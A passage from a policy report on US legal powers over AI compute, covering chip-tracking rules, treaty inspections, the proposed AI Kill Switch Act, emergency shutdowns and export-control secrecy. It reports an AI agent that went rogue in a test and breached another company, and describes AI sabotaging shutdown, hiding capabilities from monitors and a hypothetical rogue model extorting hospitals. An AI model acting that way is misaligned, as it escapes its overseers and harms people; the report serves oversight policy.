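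The department would have 210 days to send Congress its recommendations, 270 days to propose regulations, and a year to issue a final rule and begin requiring the mechanisms. If the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027. The department would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so these might not be required until the end of 2030. The requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip abroad, so it appears not to cover chips already installed overseas unless they are re-exported or transferred.

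In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which could give a cheat time to move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and Commerce could address it by requiring short-notice visits in its regulations. Rehman also notes that the 2025 bill would have required the first mechanisms within 180 days.

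The June text is also weaker than the March version on reporting. The March text that Rehman quotes says the final rule must make companies tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The June text changes "includes a reporting requirement" to "may include". Without that requirement, a company could learn that thousands of its chips had stopped replying and tell nobody. Commerce may also keep a record of each chip's location and user but doesn't have to, and random return requests would be impossible without one.

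Industry objects that the bill goes too far. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed the interview and noted that Nvidia had put nothing in writing. Nvidia's own tool has since made it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for chips in well-connected data centres.

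The June text says it does not direct officials to require a kill switch, changes to the chip's hardware, or limits on where a chip will work. This answers part of the complaint about back doors. Commerce can also waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

Most of the results would stay secret. The June text applies the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act, under which congressional committees and the GAO can obtain records that the public cannot. It also carries over that act's limits on court review. Congress could therefore check whether BIS was doing its job, but a foreign data centre that BIS wrongly accused of smuggling would have little recourse.

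The Chip Security Act is in the final defence bill, though negotiators may have changed details since June. On 9 December The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

### Inspecting compute under a treaty

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that checks on exported chips could later help to verify an international agreement on AI. The technology might transfer, but the politics would be very different, because the United States would have to accept inspections at home rather than impose them on foreign buyers as a condition of sale. The June text of the Chip Security Act exempts every chip in the United States. Nuclear safeguards have a similar imbalance, because the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. A compute treaty that gave the United States and China the same choice would leave out most of the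 compute that matters.

| Treaty measure | What it could detect | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory onwards | New chips missing from declared sites | Weeks or months |
| Random checks at declared sites | Chips that someone has moved or replaced with dummies | At the next visit |
| Monitoring power and network traffic | A large training run on declared chips | Days, if the data arrive continuously |
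| Recomputing parts of a training run | False statements about how a developer trained a model | Days or weeks, once the technique works |
| Satellites, electricity data and informants | Undeclared data centres | Possibly during construction, possibly never |

The times are rough estimates, since no country has tried any of these measures under an AI treaty. Factory counts would also not cover chips already in circulation. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 was between 9 and 50 times the amount needed for a large training run. A treaty would begin with that uncertainty, which would take years to shrink as old chips wore out or became obsolete.

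The most ambitious measure is to recompute parts of a training run. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would collect a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that accounted for each fingerprint. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training to check the records. This could expose an illegal run on declared chips, which an inventory cannot. But the records contain a developer's most valuable secrets, so both countries would have to trust the computers that did the checking.

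Slow responses are a greater problem than detection for a treaty that copies the IAEA's procedures. An Iranian opposition group revealed the undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board did not formally find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement until September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. In those 52 months, someone could have completed 17 consecutive 90-day training runs. Governments would need to agree in advance how to respond if monitoring data stopped or inspectors could not get in, instead of negotiating each time.

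A right to inspect is also of little use if nobody exercises it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. No member ever has, partly because accusing another member could damage relations and lead to an accusation in return. If the inspectorate chose sites at random, an inspection would not always imply an accusation.

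Governments will worry about what inspectors learn. In 1999 it emerged that American intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. A compute inspectorate could limit this risk by reporting only whether a site had passed, and releasing more detail to the other parties after a failure. Member governments would then have enough information to react, but voters might learn nothing for years. The IAEA publishes an annual summary of its conclusions but keeps most details about individual countries confidential.

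When the United States declares civilian nuclear sites and activities under its Additional Protocol, the president sends Congress the list. A compute treaty could similarly give national legislatures access to their government's declaration, and also to the inspectorate's findings about their own country. Legislators could then ask why a cluster was missing from the declaration, an omission that treaty partners might have no way to detect.

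## Emergency orders to shut down computing

Inspectors may discover a dangerous AI system while it is still running. An emergency shutdown power lets an official order a company to stop computing at once, before hearing its objections. Because the official acts on incomplete evidence, the order should be temporary.

Withdrawing a licence is slower and more final than issuing an emergency order. If an agency wanted to take away Larch's training licence, it would first give notice, cite a ground in the statute and let Larch reply. With an emergency order, the shutdown comes first and these steps follow. An order can also apply to a company that needs no licence, such as one that only runs finished models for customers.

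The authority to order a shutdown is different from the ability to carry it out. A cloud company can disconnect a customer immediately, whether or not it has the legal right to, while a minister may lawfully order a shutdown when nobody knows which machines to switch off.

### Closing every bank in March 1933

When Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933, depositors were withdrawing cash and gold so fast that most states had already closed their banks or limited withdrawals. Early on 6 March he ordered every bank in the country to shut through 9 March. The order was easy to carry out because many banks were already closed and most bankers wanted a pause. His legal authority was uncertain, because he relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a law from the First World War.

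Congress met on 9 March and passed the Emergency Banking Act the same day. The act confirmed the president's actions and let officials decide which banks could reopen. Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio on 12 March, and sound banks began to reopen the next day. By the end of the month people had returned about two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn in the panic.

Roosevelt publicly ordered the banks closed in his own name, so it was clear who was responsible. The order had an end date, and Congress met before then. Because the order closed every bank, he could not use it to single out an opponent's bank.

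The vote in Congress was still a weak check. The House debated the bill for about 40 minutes, and most members had not seen the text. With the banks already shut, rejecting the president's action would have caused chaos.

Officials also had discretion over which banks reopened. The head of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco thought Bank of America was insolvent, but the Treasury secretary let it reopen. The bank's founder had supported Roosevelt's campaign. The bank survived, so the decision was probably right, but depositors at a bank that stayed shut had reason to ask how officials were choosing.

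The state of emergency also outlasted the crisis by more than 40 years. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson limited American investment abroad by using the powers that Congress had widened in 1933.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

In July 2026, US representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a power to shut down AI. OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its agents went rogue during a security test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

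The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. That amount buys about 7 × 10^25 operations if an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its rated speed, which is slightly below the 10^26 threshold in most American laws. The Act applies only if the company also offers the system to others online and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

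Larch's $420 million model would be expensive enough to be covered, but Larch would be exempt until its sales were large. A developer that used its best model only internally would also be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, so officials could close or widen these gaps.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill does not mention drills, though the department could require them. Without drills, a company might not discover that its shutdown system was broken until it needed to use it.

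### What counts as an emergency

The secretary of homeland security could order a company to take "proportionate" action, including a shutdown. The secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Those two could object but not veto the order. The secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

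- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended behaviour by the system that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

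This list is too narrow in one respect. If outside testers showed that a newly released model could help someone design a pathogen, the secretary would have to wait for an incident before acting.

The last item, by contrast, is very broad. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario requires no injury or damage, although the sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. AI agents often do small things that nobody intended, so a secretary who wanted a pretext for an order could usually find one.

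Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is very slow for an emergency power. The FRONTIER Act would allow only 24 hours for the most urgent incidents.

The bill does not count incidents during structured testing, which makes sense because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. The sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain the gap. The department could argue that a test ends once an agent enters another company's computers, but it would be better for Congress to say so in the bill.

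### Fines, appeals and the bill's prospects

A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain a working switch, and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. OpenAI, which spends several times the higher fine on compute each day, could hold out for much longer. The department could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a company that defied a judge could be held in contempt of court.

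The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order. The secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident, the action ordered and the company involved, but the bill sets no deadline for that either. Unlike Roosevelt's bank closure, a shutdown could therefore last indefinitely without a vote.

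AI safety groups welcomed the proposal. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it lapses in January, Lieu will be well placed to revive it, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the chamber. He also plans to release a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure by the end of the year, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026).

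### Why officials could not simply cut the power

If a company could not or would not stop a rogue system, officials might try to cut off its electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, examined whether American authorities could do this quickly and lawfully. They analysed US legal powers and institutions and worked through a hypothetical incident, but did not run a drill. They place cutting the power last in a series of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise:

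| Response | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the model |
| 2. Disconnect the system from networks and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud company |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator |
| 5. Force others to cut its network connections | Internet companies and the data centre's operator |
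| 6. Cut its grid electricity | The utility, grid operator or government |

In their hypothetical incident, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting money from them. The original developer has no control over the adapted version, and false records keep the firm from noticing what is happening.

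Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power in such a case. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that electricity law does not provide for suddenly disconnecting a site because of what its computers are doing. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically need a court order, which might come too late. Even a prompt order might not be enough, because data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

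The government uses its emergency powers over electricity to prevent blackouts. Between May and July 2026, the Energy Department issued six emergency authorisations for two grid operators in regions with many data centres, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that an order in October allowed a distributor to direct large customers to backup power. A data centre that obeys such an instruction can keep computing on its own generators.

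Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals settle who decides to stop a system but neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. This is a little unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires companies to maintain a switch and the department to verify that they have obeyed an order. But the criticism fits their hypothetical case well, because the mid-sized firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it, and the developer could not switch off a copy it did not control.

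No court has tested their reading of the law, and they accept that officials might disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. Most companies would probably also stop a rogue model as soon as an official called, if only to avoid lawsuits. The gap matters most when a company is unreachable, disputes the danger or has lost control of its own systems. A current list of large sites with a contact for each, and a judge on duty at all hours, would save time at little cost.

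### Other customers in the same data centre

Suppose Larch loses control of a model running on 30,000 of a site's 100,000 chips. A hospital group, a bank and a university rent the rest. Officials are right that the model has to stop, but closing the site would also stop the other renters' work. The other 70,000 chips cost about $3.4 million a day to rent, and an interruption at the hospitals could do far more harm than that.

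The law should require the narrowest stop that is likely to work. The operator would disconnect Larch's chips first, and close the site only if that failed. If the first attempt took ten minutes and failed, the model would have that much longer to do damage, so officials should be able to skip it when they have good evidence that it would fail. Operators can reduce the delay by keeping large customers on separate equipment and recording in advance which customers cannot tolerate an interruption, though this preparation costs money.

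Warning the hospitals would be harder to justify. If they needed half an hour to switch to another system, the dangerous model would run for another half-hour. It would be better to require hospitals to keep a tested backup at a different site.

Customers also need their own way to ask for service to resume. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the AI company could appeal. The company would have to notify the model's users, but not others who rented chips in the same building. Even an order about a single model can affect people it was not meant for. Roll Call reported that in June 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for everyone because it could not tell which users were the foreign nationals whose access the government had restricted.

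Compensation would come afterwards, so it would not delay the shutdown. Congress would need to promise it in the statute, because the Constitution may not require it. In 1952 the Supreme Court denied oil companies compensation for terminals in Manila that the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. A duty to pay might make officials hesitate in a real emergency, but it would also encourage them to shut down as little as possible.

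### An order against an opponent's supplier

Suppose an opposition party uses one company's models to translate leaflets, answer voters' questions and plan canvassing. Three weeks before an election, the secretary of homeland security orders the company to shut the models down because an agent ignored an instruction. The evidence is secret, and the president can dismiss the secretary and both officials the secretary must consult.

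A government might well misuse its power over an AI supplier. By September 2026, a court had struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company's appeal to the secretary could take a week, a third of the time left in the campaign. The company could also ask the appeals court to suspend the order, but the court might not act in time. If the order were ruled unlawful after the election, the ruling would do little to help the party that had lost.

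Narrow orders protect other customers in a shared data centre, but they also make it easier to single out an opponent. Roosevelt avoided that danger by closing every bank, but closing every AI company would usually do too much damage. The law therefore has to rely on quick review by someone the president cannot dismiss.

A judge could approve each order by telephone, as American judges already do with some urgent search warrants. This might take an hour or two at night, which could be too long if a system was spreading. Congress could let the secretary act first in those cases. Foreign intelligence law similarly lets the attorney general authorise emergency surveillance, but requires them to inform a judge at the time and apply for approval within seven days.

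Seven days would be too long during an election campaign. A shutdown order could instead lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, and the law could bar the secretary from issuing another on the same facts. Neither rule would delay the initial shutdown, but a company could restart a dangerous system if the government failed to assemble its evidence within three days.

The secretary should also have to record the reasons before signing, and send them with the evidence to the leaders of both parties in Congress within 24 hours. Writing a page of reasons might take ten minutes and would make it harder to invent a better justification later. Congress could also require evidence that serious harm had occurred or was imminent. That would take longer, perhaps hours, because officials would have to establish what the system was likely to do.

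Judges often defer to the executive on national security, and few could assess a model's logs without help. The courts could choose a small panel of engineers with security clearances in advance to advise judges. The panel would need access to the company's records as well as the government's, because otherwise it would hear only the secretary's account of what the model had done.

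## Checks on the government's own power over compute

A judge can overturn a shutdown order only if somebody knows about it and has the right to sue. The same is true of every other decision officials make under their powers over compute, including those on export licences and locks on chips. To check how officials use these powers, the law can require them to publish their decisions and give written reasons. A court can decide whether they had legal authority, and a legislative committee can question them and demand their documents. An order, or the power to issue it, can also have an expiry date.

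### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons, so on 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running them on the government's behalf. Truman reported to Congress the next day and offered to accept whatever it decided, but Congress took no action.

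The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had acted unlawfully. No statute let him seize the mills, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents that power in labour disputes. Truman returned the mills at once, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

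Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's authorisation. Presidential power is then at its greatest, because it includes everything Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome depends on the circumstances.
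3. The president acts against Congress's express or implied will. Presidential power is then at its weakest, because it rests on the Constitution alone.

Jackson thought Truman had acted against Congress's will.

The steel case would be a good precedent if a president simply took over private data centres. The owners would know immediately who had given the order and would have strong reason to sue. But the government mostly controls compute through export law, where Congress has given the executive broad powers. Chip companies also need further licences from the same officials, which gives them a reason to bargain instead of going to court.

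### What export-control law leaves out

Most American agencies have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act. Before adopting a rule, they normally publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them. People harmed by a decision can ask a court whether it was arbitrary or unlawful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from nearly all of these requirements. The exemption, one sentence in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section, preserves formal hearings for companies facing fines.

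The previous export law had a similar exemption, but in the U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress at least stated its intent that officials publish draft rules for comment when practicable. The 2018 act's section on procedure has no such statement.

The 2018 act also keeps most licensing secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must withhold licence applications, licences and evidence from its investigations unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the D.C. Circuit upheld similar secrecy under the earlier law. A group that tracks weapons technology had asked for licence applications, and the Commerce Department gave it totals but withheld much of the detail.

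Congress has much better access than the public. The chair and the senior minority-party member of a responsible committee can each demand any information BIS has obtained under the export regulations. This is an unusually strong right for the minority, which usually depends on the majority to force officials to produce documents. But the committee cannot publish confidential material unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. The section also sets no penalty for officials who ignore a request.

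Since August 2025, the U.S. Code's *Licensing* section has also required a report to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee on the previous year's licence applications. The report must give the applicant, buyer, item, value and decision, but it covers only buyers that are both in arms-embargoed countries and on one of two government blacklists. It would not have to include a licence to sell 50,000 H200s to a Chinese company on neither list.

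The president must also notify the two committees before any change to the export regulations and explain the change. The act sets no minimum notice period, so a message on the morning of publication might be enough.

BIS used the exemption from public comment for its November 2026 rule on chips in overseas data centres. Johnson reported that the department cited the 2018 act as its authority to adopt the 132-page rule without prior notice. This was routine, as an April 2026 chip rule in the Federal Register has a standard paragraph claiming the same exemption.

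The November rule also formally cancelled the AI diffusion rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. For the previous 18 months, the diffusion rule had remained law, and companies had relied on officials' promise not to enforce it.

If BIS had published a draft of the rule in August, data centres in Malaysia could have spent the autumn stockpiling chips. That is a good argument for putting chip controls into effect without warning, but not for skipping public comment altogether. Congress could let chip rules take effect at once and have them expire after six months unless BIS has published a response to the public's objections.

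Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, explains that courts can still hear constitutional claims, and can stop BIS if it plainly violates a clear and specific prohibition in the statute. Two earlier challengers failed because neither could identify such a prohibition. A company that merely thinks a BIS decision was unwise therefore has almost no chance in court.

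### Licences in return for a share of revenue

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China if it paid the government 15% of the revenue. In December he offered licences for the more powerful H200 at 25%, with similar arrangements for AMD and Intel. The government had first asked for 50%, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), which summarises Jensen Huang's testimony to House committees. Huang proposed 15% and eventually accepted 25%.

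Days after the White House's deal was announced in August, Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality* reported that officials were still working out whether the deal was legal and how it would operate.

The Trump administration found a formal basis for the H200 payments in January 2026. Nvidia's H200s come from Taiwan, but those bound for China must first pass through the United States for independent testing. When they arrive, customs officers collect a 25% import duty. Trump imposed the duty under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The duty applies to a narrow set of chips that are not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026).

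Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group and wants someone to sue, objects that the 2018 act forbids any fee in connection with an application for an export licence, that only Congress can impose taxes, and that the Constitution's Export Clause bans any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state.

The government could reply that the duty is a tariff on imports, which Congress has authorised. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in 1976, when it let the president use Section 232 to charge licence fees on imported oil. But President Ford's fees were meant to reduce oil imports, whereas Trump's duty exempts nearly every chip that stays in the country. Importers can also usually reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that no refund is available here. The duty therefore works much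 more like a charge for exporting to China than a protection against imports.

In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Export Clause barred the government from applying a port charge to exports, even though the charge was only 0.125% of a cargo's value. The government may charge exporters for services, but a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much its owner uses a port. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, argued that the 15% share was obviously not a payment for services either.

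The constitutional argument is weaker for the H20, because Nvidia could ship those chips directly from Taiwan and the Export Clause may protect only goods leaving American soil. Routing the H200 through the United States let Trump collect a tariff, but it also made that tariff look more like a tax on American exports.

No court appears to have ruled on the arrangement. Dong lists many possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, American customers whose orders are late, and states that would collect less tax if the payments reduced Nvidia's profits. A rival would have to show that the licences depended on the payment, which Trump has said publicly. But a court could strike down the payment and leave the licences in place, so the rival might win and gain nothing. American companies that depend on BIS also have good reason not to antagonise it by suing.

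Few chips have gone to China under the deal, which makes it harder to show an injury. BIS has licensed nearly 580,000 H200s, with almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If each sold for $25,000, the duty would come to about $3.6 billion. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

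Congress has asked questions but has not changed anything. In September 2025 three House Democrats, Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025), urged the president to reverse the deal and send officials to brief Congress. The public learned of the 50% demand only in December 2026, when the House committees released the transcripts of Huang's 11 hours of closed testimony. This was useful work by the legislature, although the explanation of the government's bargain came from Huang, who sells the chips.

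### An order against licensing, then a licence requirement

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary system for advanced AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a system a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners.

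The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of that statement.

Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Officials use these letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may allow. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The government was reportedly worried about a way around the safeguards against using the models for hacking. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. It could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

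BIS has used such letters fairly often for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A restriction on all foreigners was new. The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis when it acted.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick cited two legal grounds, a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm saw a factual basis for the military intelligence concern, given what the models could reportedly do, but called a worldwide restriction on that basis unprecedented. The letter also departed from BIS's earlier advice that remote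 use through the cloud was not an export.

In Jackson's terms, the government was claiming Congress's authorisation. The best evidence against that claim was the pending Remote Access Security Act, because Congress would hardly need to grant BIS a power the agency already had. The equivalent evidence in the steel case was stronger, because Congress had rejected the power Truman wanted, while it was still considering this one.

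Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Around the end of the month he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that he did so after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments. Legion then dropped its case, according to *Diana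 Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No judge decided whether the letter was lawful, so BIS can still make the same claim in the future.

Kessler answered questions about the letter at a House budget hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that a letter, unlike a licence, did not need approval from the other departments BIS consults. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models beforehand. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but insisted that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, done by another part of the Commerce Department. The committee could not easily check that answer in a public hearing.

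### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

On 26 June, while most of the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general release.

OpenAI had no licence to apply for and no refusal to appeal. It could in theory have declined the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path, which makes it hard to regard that path as wholly voluntary.

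In late July the administration was close to finishing the framework that the June order required. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that nobody outside the administration was sure how the review would work or whether it would really be voluntary. In early August the government reportedly finished the framework but chose not to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

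### From models to chips

The June letter, the staged release of GPT-5.6 and the August framework restrict models, but none limits how many chips a company can own or what it can train. They matter for compute because the letter relied on the 2018 act that also governs chip exports, and both kinds of control are exempt from public comment and ordinary court review.

BIS has already used private letters to control chips. In August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter to stop selling its best chips to China without a licence, more than a month before it published general rules. It did the same for the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use.

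The claim that giving a foreigner access to a model is an export could have much wider effects if officials applied it to computing power. Suppose BIS sent such a letter to the cloud company that rents 100,000 chips to Larch, the imaginary start-up. Larch has foreign engineers, so it might have to stop training until it could rearrange its staff or get a licence. If that took about two and a half weeks, as long as the Anthropic dispute, Larch would pay roughly $84 million in rent for idle chips. A judge might well reject the letter, but Larch would probably need to settle before it got a ruling.

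### The five questions, episode by episode

| Episode | Who answers? | To whom? | On what information? | With what consequence? | Who checks the forum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | Truman and Sawyer | Federal courts | A public order and evidence from both sides | Truman returned the mills | Congress, which could change the law |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | BIS, though the Treasury and National Security Council wrote the rule | Two committees with a right to notice | The published rule | None so far | Voters |
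| Revenue share | Trump | House committees, which questioned Nvidia | The proclamation and Huang's testimony | None so far | Voters |
| Controls on Anthropic's models | Lutnick and Kessler | A House committee; briefly a court | A letter officials had not published, and Kessler's answers | None for officials, who lifted the controls after a deal | Voters; higher courts |
| GPT-5.6 | No named official | Nobody with a clear right to ask | OpenAI's announcements | None | No forum to check |
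| Order 14409 and the August framework | Trump and the departments he instructed | Congress, if it holds hearings | The order, but not the framework or the test | None so far | Voters |

A forum imposed a consequence only in the steel case. But Congress still has leverage over BIS, which was asking it to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Members could make part of that money conditional on publication of the August framework. Democrats, several of whom criticised the Anthropic letter at the July hearing, will control the House from January and will be able to call hearings that the present majority has not called.

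### Disclosure, courts and an override

The critics mostly accept that the government needs some power to act quickly. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that officials disclose the restriction and courts can review it. Congress might also be able to override it. The think tank warns that secret rules could let one political party become a "trusted partner" before an election while excluding the other. It also worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested. It gives no evidence that either has happened,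 but the public would have little way of finding out.

The government has good reasons for some secrecy. A published account of how to get around a model's safeguards would help hackers until the developer fixed the problem. Developers who knew exactly what was in the classified test could train their models to do badly on it. A letter can also take effect on the day officials discover a danger, while consulting four departments and the public could take months. Kessler told the committee that more regulation did not mean more national security.

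These arguments justify keeping technical details secret for a while, but not hiding which official issued an order, which law it rests on, whom it affects and when it ends. Officials could publish a page with that information on the day they act, and leave out everything a hacker could use.

Courts can deal with secret evidence too. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell wind farms near a navy site in Oregon. The law barred courts from reviewing his decision, but in 2014 an appeals court held that Ralls had a constitutional right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Congress could add a similar right to the 2018 act for any company that receives a letter, and let a judge read the classified evidence in private. The judge should have to rule within days, because Legion's case ended before the court could reach the main question.

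A congressional override would probably be the weakest of the critics' remedies, because the president could veto it, as with arms sales and under the AI Overwatch Act. An expiry date would put the burden of acting on BIS instead of Congress. Congress could make every letter lapse after 60 days unless BIS replaced it with a published rule that applied equally to all companies. Officials could still act the same day, but they could not keep regulating one company through private letters.

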